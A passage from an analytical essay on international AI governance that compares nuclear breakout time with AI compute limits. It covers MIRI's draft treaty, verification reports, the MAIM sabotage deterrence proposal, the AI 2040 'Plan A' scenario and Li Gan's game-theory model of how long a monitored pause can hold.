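10^26 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

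The 10^26 figure is only an illustration, since nobody has established how much compute a dangerous model would take. The next table varies the other assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Compute still needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 290 days |
| Better algorithms halve the compute required | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 145 days |
| Training starts from a model that saves 90 percent of the work | 10^25 FLOP | 29 days |
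| Both of these | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 14 days |
| 100,000 chips instead of 10,000, with no other change | 10^26 FLOP | 29 days |

Algorithms could well improve that much. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the compute needed halves in under eight months, so the 290-day estimate would be out of date before the training run finished.

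The 90 percent saving is an assumption, chosen to match the share of enrichment work already done in uranium enriched to 20 percent. The separative work equation gives the exact amount of work remaining for uranium, but there is no such equation for AI models. The saving from an existing model depends on what it can already do and what its new owner wants it to do.

### Problems with the comparison

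The significant quantity is a convention, but it has a physical basis, and experts who dispute it usually differ by a factor of about two. No comparable figure exists for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher et al., 2025) acknowledges that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained, so it treats large training runs as a "rough proxy" for dangerous development. In the example, the government would need 29 days if the dangerous level were 10^25 FLOP and nearly eight years if it were 10^27 FLOP. By comparison, most published estimates for Iran in autumn 2013 were within a factor of three of each other.

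An AI agreement would also have trouble reducing the stockpile of trained models. The JCPOA lengthened breakout time partly by removing nearly all of Iran's enriched uranium. Model weights are digital files, which people can copy without losing the original, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The weights of many are public, and an agreement could not take those back.

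Falling compute requirements have no real counterpart in enrichment. Iran could build better centrifuges, as companies build better chips, and its IR-6 was about eight times as productive as its IR-1. But a significant quantity still took the same amount of separative work, given the same feed and tails. AI researchers improve training methods as well as chips. According to the 2024 estimate, one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A fixed limit on training compute therefore allows more capable models every year.

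Nuclear plants and AI chips both have ordinary uses, but inspectors can more easily tell what a nuclear plant is making. Centrifuges that produce weapons-grade uranium release particles that inspectors can collect, and Baker found no obvious equivalent for AI. A chip that answers customers' questions can also train a prohibited model. Governments would want to protect the first use, which benefits many people, while banning the second.

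Supporters of chip limits reply that the chips are scarce and traceable. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML alone builds the lithography machines needed to make them, and two or three firms dominate production of the specialized memory they use. Data centers with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Baker considered this supply chain more concentrated than uranium's, although China is developing its own.

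This is a good way to count a country's chips, but it doesn't help estimate how much compute a dangerous model would need, or how much of that work existing models have already done. In the calculation above, governments could measure the 4 × 10^18 fairly well, but the 10^26 would remain a guess. Iran's situation today is nearly the reverse, because analysts know how much work it takes to enrich a weapon's worth of uranium but not how many centrifuges the country has.

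### The November 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would halt progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. They write that neither government was concerned enough in 2025 to accept a halt, so they also suggest a series of smaller steps toward one.

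The draft's main limits are on training runs and on groups of chips:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of older models with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
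| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

Countries would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. By the paper's calculation, a cluster of this size, running at half its top speed in a faster, less precise number format, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

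The 10^24 limit is lower than the compute used to train some models already in public use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times the limit. It is set low because its authors do not know where the danger begins. The limit is therefore more like the JCPOA's 3.67 percent enrichment cap than the significant quantity. It is meant to keep countries well short of the dangerous level, and crossing it would not by itself produce a superintelligence.

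The 10,000 chips in the example would reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than three days, and 100,000 chips would reach it in about seven hours. Weekly visits like those to Iran's plants would be too infrequent, so the draft requires continuous on-site monitoring with inspectors, cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. If inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off.

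#### Keeping the chips

The paper also describes a stricter agreement that would dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others far more time to intervene. It instead accepts a shorter breakout time to keep the benefits of existing AI services, provided that monitoring is good enough. The JCPOA's negotiators made a similar choice when they let Iran keep 6,104 centrifuges, and Iran later used those machines to exceed the deal's limits.

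The draft would also let the coalition's council limit the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country could build up the capacity for a rapid breakout. Such a limit would matter in a long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that latent breakout capacity grows as countries install more chips, even if nobody trains a more advanced model.

#### The research ban

Limits on chips would soon be out of date if algorithms kept improving. If they became three times as efficient each year, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to about five chips after one year and about two after the second to give the same protection. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which the authors consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They therefore propose banning research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, with exceptions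 for narrower uses such as medical diagnosis.

This is the hardest part of the draft to verify, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and it suggests interviews, employment checks and protection for whistleblowers. These measures might expose a large organized effort, but the draft acknowledges that a few people working on a different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers.

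#### Leaving the agreement

The agreement would have no end date, so it would avoid the JCPOA's sunset problem. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required only six months' notice and ran for 15 years, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

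Twelve months' notice would be useful warning if the departing country cooperated, but a government that leaves to build superintelligence has little reason to surrender its chips first. The 290-day training run in the example would also fit inside the notice period. The paper cites North Korea, which left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Its draft agreement would therefore let the remaining members take "Protective Actions" against a former member that tried to build superintelligence. These could include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes.

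### How much could inspectors verify?

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examined whether countries could check each other's compliance with several kinds of AI agreement. To avoid being too hopeful, they made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to spread training across many data centers with little loss of efficiency.
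- Algorithms may improve quickly.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover that secret work too.

Some agreements already passed this test. Countries could verify a joint project to which they all contributed, because they would see from the project how their resources were being used. They could also verify transfers of chips or knowledge, if the giver could tolerate the risk of misuse. Rules on what data centers compute, which the draft treaty depends on, were not verifiable in 2025, but Harack and colleagues thought they could become verifiable after five years of serious effort. They expected detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain difficult to verify even then.

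One of their schemes would require special monitoring hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both sides had inspected and trusted. The scheme would check samples of work without revealing military or commercial secrets. Cryptography could in principle provide similar assurance, but some methods are still very slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which Baker co-wrote, cites a test in which proving a single run of a fairly small language model took more than 13 minutes.

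The two groups seem to disagree, since Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. Much of the difference comes from what they ask governments to accept. The draft treaty would put foreign inspectors in data centers and shut down any chips they could not verify, while Harack and colleagues wanted a system that would also protect military and intelligence secrets. The Oxford estimate is the better guide to an agreement between rivals unwilling to shut down sensitive work.

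### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, each major power would know that the others could sabotage its AI infrastructure if it sought dominance through superintelligence. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article in Time, recommends that the United States make clear that any destabilizing AI project will "provoke retaliation", and that it expand its surveillance and cyberattack capabilities.

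This approach is attractive because rivals would not have to trust each other, agree on a limit or wait five years for monitoring equipment. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still recommended some cooperation to keep the threat from causing a war. They said governments should explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let others see some of what happens inside them.

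But a threat of sabotage requires much of the same knowledge as an agreement, because a government has to discover a dangerous project, find the data centers and act before the project succeeds. Nuclear retaliation can deter an attack even though it comes afterward, but sabotage may be too late once a rival has built a superintelligence. MAIM therefore has more in common with Israel's attacks on unfinished reactors in Iraq and Syria than with nuclear deterrence.

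The agreement also needs a clear line between ordinary and threatening AI development. Without one, a country might mistake a foreign company's large commercial training run for a bid for dominance. A treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP would give everyone a known line, though the number may be arbitrary.

The strikes of June 2025 stopped enrichment at Iran's known plants, but inspectors then lost track of the uranium. Similarly, an attack on a data center could destroy thousands of scarce chips and delay a project considerably, but it would not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere. The victim would also have a strong reason to hide its next data center.

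The draft agreement's Protective Actions include the same kinds of attack as MAIM. But its members would normally try inspections and sanctions first, and they would promise in advance not to retaliate against a justified strike, which a country attacked under MAIM would not have done.

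## 2026: estimates of how fast a secret AI project could catch up

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI models do much of the work of building their successors. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for the leading developers in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Among other things, it would make them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

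One objection to slowing AI development is that a rival may not slow down too. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A country could lose a lead of that size by slowing down alone, or by slowing down under an agreement that its partner cheats on. In both cases, the danger depends on how long the rival needs to catch up.

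### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for a slowdown by agreement. It is a year-by-year scenario by a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. They call it Plan A because it is what they recommend, not what they predict. In the scenario, the United States and China act together to delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

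The two governments first have to gain control of the world's AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes three steps:

1. The governments order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check that they do.
2. They locate the chips that already exist. Most are in giant data centers, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC lead to the rest.
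3. They move the chips into licensed data centers, where each side can inspect what the other is running.

Engineers would need a year or two to get the monitoring equipment ready. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan, the equipment would cost several billion dollars at first and then add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center.

Under Plan A, companies briefly pause training after an agreement in 2029, then resume in January 2030 under a shared ceiling on capability, which the two governments raise together. In 2035 they stop at the level of top human experts and spend five years using those systems for safety research.

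### How many chips a country could hide

The scenario's supplement on covert projects first estimates how much compute a government could hide from inspectors. It assumes that China starts competently diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States competently carries out the plan's countermeasures. A reader quotes the result in a comment on *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up post on open questions. The median estimate is that China could hide roughly 0.5 percent of the world's AI compute, equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 80 percent confidence interval is 0.1 to 1.4 percent.

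Alexander's post says the governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is close to the top of the supplement's range, so it corresponds to a case where cheating succeeds rather than the most likely case.

Estimates of chip smuggling provide a check on these figures. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Inspectors could not trace these chips directly from sales records. But if 1.5 million H100s are 0.5 percent of the world's compute when the deal starts, the total is about 300 million, and 660,000 is about 0.2 percent of that. Many smuggled chips may also be in large data centers that inspectors would visit anyway. The estimate for Plan A is therefore consistent with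 the smuggling through 2025, though it leaves less room for several more years of growing smuggling.

A government could also try to train a model on linked ordinary devices instead of AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A estimates that training one leading model this way would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. No government could enlist hundreds of millions of devices in secret. The largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, and it used AI chips.

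### How slowly a hidden project would advance

Estimating how fast a secret project could catch up requires converting its share of compute into time. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, by a factor of six, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. The team calls this figure central to any estimate of what limits on compute can achieve, and says most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

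Suppose that a leading company racing at full speed would need 18 months, the group's illustrative figure, to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Suppose also that the guessed sixfold slowdown applies again for every further factor of ten in compute. A rough estimate of how long a secret project would take then depends on how much compute the racing company has.

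| Share of world compute in the hidden project | If the racing company has 10 percent of world compute | If it has 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 15 years | 54 years |
| 1.5 percent | 7 years | 23 years |

Astral Codex Ten reports that the group expects a project with 1.5 percent to need "somewhere north of a decade", which falls between the two figures in the bottom row. The low end of the group's range would shorten the 15 years to about 8. A hidden project would therefore be slow under most but not all of these assumptions, and seven years is shorter than the agreement.

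A secret project could catch up faster if spies stole the weights of a model from a monitored data center, which would save the project from training its own. It could also use algorithms that leak from legal research. Plan A makes this easier because, in its main version, companies publish all their training code so that outsiders can check how safe it is. One of its authors estimates that a covert project could then use 38 percent of the legal projects' progress, compared with 7 percent if auditors kept the algorithms secret.

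The same author puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal at around 20 percent. That is high for a project with half a percent of the world's chips, and it suggests he does not fully trust the calculation. But he worries more that the deal itself will fail. A co-author estimates a 50 percent chance that it will break down or seriously weaken within ten years. The Iran deal supports that ranking of the risks, since it broke down publicly while inspectors were still at work, not because someone found a secret plant.

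### How long a lead lasts

Plan A's estimate starts from a stock of hidden chips, while *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by Texas A&M economist Li Gan, starts from the gap between a leading national program and a follower.

The follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at a speed a. It also learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the follower draws level after a time T*:

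T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a

The ratio u compares what the follower gains from diffusion with what it gains from its own research at the moment the leader stops.

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that the follower is about six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. The formula fits both estimates if u is about 3.9 and δ about 0.13, which means that diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress at first. In the first month, the follower closes the gap at a rate of about a sixth a month, which would take six months if it continued. But the follower has less left to learn from the leader as the gap narrows, so its progress slows. After six months, 31 percent of the gap remains, and the follower needs another six months to close it.

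If this account of diffusion is right, a six-month lead therefore allows a pause of 12 months before the follower catches up. Nobody has measured diffusion directly. With the same 12-month catch-up time, diffusion could account for anywhere from 58 percent of the follower's progress, if the lead is eight months, to 94 percent, if the lead is four.

#### What a 90-day wait would cost

By the same formula, a leader that stopped completely for 60 days would lose 29 percent of its lead, and one that stopped for 90 days would lose 41 percent. Amodei's rule would reduce the lead by less, because developers could keep working with their older models during the wait. The rule would apply again to each much stronger model.

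Gan simulated a similar rule, under which the leader's researchers may use only the model from some months earlier, while the follower has no limits. The rule lowered the probability that the leader's program causes a catastrophe from 75 to 68 percent, but raised the probability that either program does from 80 to 87 percent. It slows the leader most toward the end, when models are strongest and most dangerous, which gives the follower time to build a dangerous model of its own and nearly catch up.

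These probabilities are based on a scenario in which unrestrained development ends in catastrophe three times out of four, so only their direction matters much. Amodei's wait may also be shorter than the lag in the simulation. Still, the result is a reason to seek the same rule for both countries, which would require a way to detect cheating.

### The shrinking response window

Suppose that both countries pause and the follower secretly starts again. The leader needs a time D to detect this and a time ℓ to restart its own program. It keeps its lead if

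D + ℓ < catch-up time

or if the agreed pause runs out before the follower draws level. Olli Heinonen had split Iran's breakout time in much the same way, into time for detection and time for action.

If both countries comply, the gap between them stays the same, but the time to respond to cheating shrinks as the pause goes on. Companies keep installing chips to serve their customers, and a government that cheats can use those chips for research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as if it had started on the first day.

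In the formula, this halves u from 3.9 to 1.95, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.2. After two years it is 5.1 months. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up as the follower's AI improves, gives 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret program would find it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later, even though neither country's best model had changed.

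### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Gan then asks when two governments would both sign an agreement and keep it. Each government gives a value to four outcomes:

- **Both pause:** 2.5
- **It cheats and the other does not respond:** 3.2
- **Both race:** 1.0
- **It waits while the other advances:** 0.6

Inspectors make discoveries at random, at an average rate of m a month. The chance that they find nothing during a response window of w months is e^(−mw). If they find the secret program in time, the other country restarts and both are in a race. Cheating does not pay if its average value is no higher than that of a mutual pause:

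(1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383. With a 12-month window, the inspectors must average at least 0.032 discoveries a month. If the window is half as long, the required rate doubles.

Monitoring also lowers each government's payoff, in the example by 27 for every unit of m. A mutual pause is worth only 1.5 more to each government than a race, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 discoveries a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

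| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Discoveries a month needed to deter cheating | Within the 0.0556 that both would pay for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | No |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

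Deterring cheating does not require a high chance of catching it. On the first day of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that would deter a government with these values has only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret program in time. If a government cheated anyway, it would succeed about two times in three. To catch nine cheats in ten, inspectors would need to make 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times the rate the governments in the example would ever pay for. A country that thinks a rival's success would be a disaster might therefore find this agreement useless from the start.

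#### How far to trust month 18.9

The paper does not offer 18.9 months as a forecast. Gan says plainly that no evidence guides the values the governments place on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is an invented number too. The date moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
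| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The agreement also requires, and verifies, equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does not learn from it | Never |

In the example, the pause lasts 36 months. At half the cost, the agreement holds until month 31.8. By then, a cheat would have too little time left to catch up before the pause ends.

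The paper also assumes that a follower gains something important by passing a leader that has stopped, which may not be true. In one of Gan's cases, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader stays stopped for all 36 months. The follower gets ahead, but its research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader still reaches top-expert AI first, in month 39.6, compared with about month 48 for the follower by the model's equations. If only the first to reach top-expert AI gains anything, this follower has no reason to cheat. If a temporary lead is enough, for example because a country could use it to attack its rival's computers, the shorter window is the right one.

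The threat to restart deters a cheat only if the cheat believes it. When the risks are very high, the threat may not be believable, because a government that expects a race to end in catastrophe might prefer to let the cheat win. With the scenario's own probabilities instead of the example's milder ones, the threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement holds only until month 10.4.

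As long as compute grows during a pause, a cheat who starts later catches up sooner. This part of the argument depends least on invented numbers. It means that an agreement with a fixed detection standard will become weaker over time, even if everyone obeys it. Gan suggests tightening the standard over time or ending the pause earlier.

### Should compute keep growing during a slowdown?

Plan A lets the world keep building AI data centers. It favors progress from more chips over progress from better algorithms, because algorithms leak to hidden projects, while inspectors can count and guard chips. Plenty of spare compute would also let companies choose safer but less efficient training methods.

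This seems to contradict Gan, but the two mostly cover different ways of cheating. Under Plan A, new chips go straight from monitored factories to monitored data centers, so a sneak-out with hidden chips would not benefit from growth in chip production. In Gan's example, the follower reaches top-expert AI in about four years because its compute keeps doubling. By the same equations, it would need more than 20 years with a fixed stock of chips.

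Growth in compute helps a government that dashes, either by turning its declared data centers to forbidden training or by leaving the agreement. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the forecaster Tom Davidson's criticism that Plan A piles up "dry tinder", because if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with far more compute than before. Plan A rates a collapse as more likely than a successful covert project, so this is the more serious danger.

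Their answer is to build the new American data centers in Mongolia and the new Chinese ones in Canada. China could then easily seize the American data centers, and the United States the Chinese ones, so each owner would prepare to destroy its own if the deal failed. Both sides would then fall back on smaller reserves agreed on beforehand. This depends on both governments destroying expensive data centers in the middle of a crisis, each trusting the other to do the same. An agreement should not rely on this plan if there is an easier way to limit the danger.

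One alternative is to restrict chips and let algorithms improve. A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, and the group lists it as a serious variant that might be easier to enforce. But better algorithms make small stocks of chips more dangerous, which led Scher and colleagues to propose a research ban. Astral Codex Ten warns that if dangerous AI ever needs only the computers of a university department, no agreement between governments that distrust each other can work. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that sharing a very efficient algorithm only between the US and Chinese governments would not solve this, since either could run it unseen.

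A compromise would be to let compute grow while the shared ceiling rises and to stop the growth when the long pause begins in 2035. Plan A already includes tradable limits on new compute, so the governments would have the means to stop it. In Gan's model, the window would then stop shrinking.

That would matter more for Plan A than for Gan's main example, because Plan A makes the resulting AI systems available to everyone. By 2035, the two countries might be nearly level. Gan finds that if the countries are level, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so an agreement can hold only if a small lead is not decisive. If a cheater needs a six-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, the agreement in the example never works. If it needs 12 months, the agreement works until month 12.4, and if it needs 18, until month 22.8, whereas Plan A's final pause lasts 60 months.

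The comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A. On the first day of Gan's example, the cheapest sufficient monitoring takes 31 months on average to find a secret program. Inspectors with permanent equipment inside every declared data center should find forbidden training there much sooner. If the equipment really adds no more than 1 percent to the cost of a data center, the price will not deter governments. But nobody has yet proven that the equipment will work against a state that controls the building.

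### How much notice a country should give before leaving

A government that wants to leave an agreement may not need to cheat, because it could give notice and withdraw. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would require 12 months' notice, while Finke recommends four months.

The shorter figure is based on how fast a data center can be built. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data center for them. The members should be free to resume their own development before the outsider can use it. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data center is 12 months, but builders have completed one leading facility in about four. Four months is short notice for an international agreement, but about 28 percent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice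 periods that short or shorter.

This reasoning considers only the country that leaves. The countries that stay would want a long notice period because it gives them time to prepare. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, so four months' notice would give the others nearly that long. They would lose most of this benefit if the departing country broke the limits before the notice expired.

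Finke also assumes that members could neither prevent an outsider from building up compute nor detect the buildup in advance. If governments controlled chip sales as tightly as Plan A proposes, they would have earlier warning and could accept a longer notice period. The time needed to build data centers also protects members only against a country that still has to build them. After several years of growth under Plan A, a departing member would already have the data centers and chips, and could start training as soon as the agreement no longer bound it.

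Finke looked at nuclear, biological and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would end. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but, like the sunsets in the Iran deal, it could come before the danger has passed. Companies that expected the limits to end could also spend the last months preparing to race. Finke recommends a fixed period followed by conditions for safe development, which a new organization would work out after the agreement took effect. Governments would therefore have to sign before they knew what conditions would end the agreement. Finke keeps a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, partly because few governments would sign without one.
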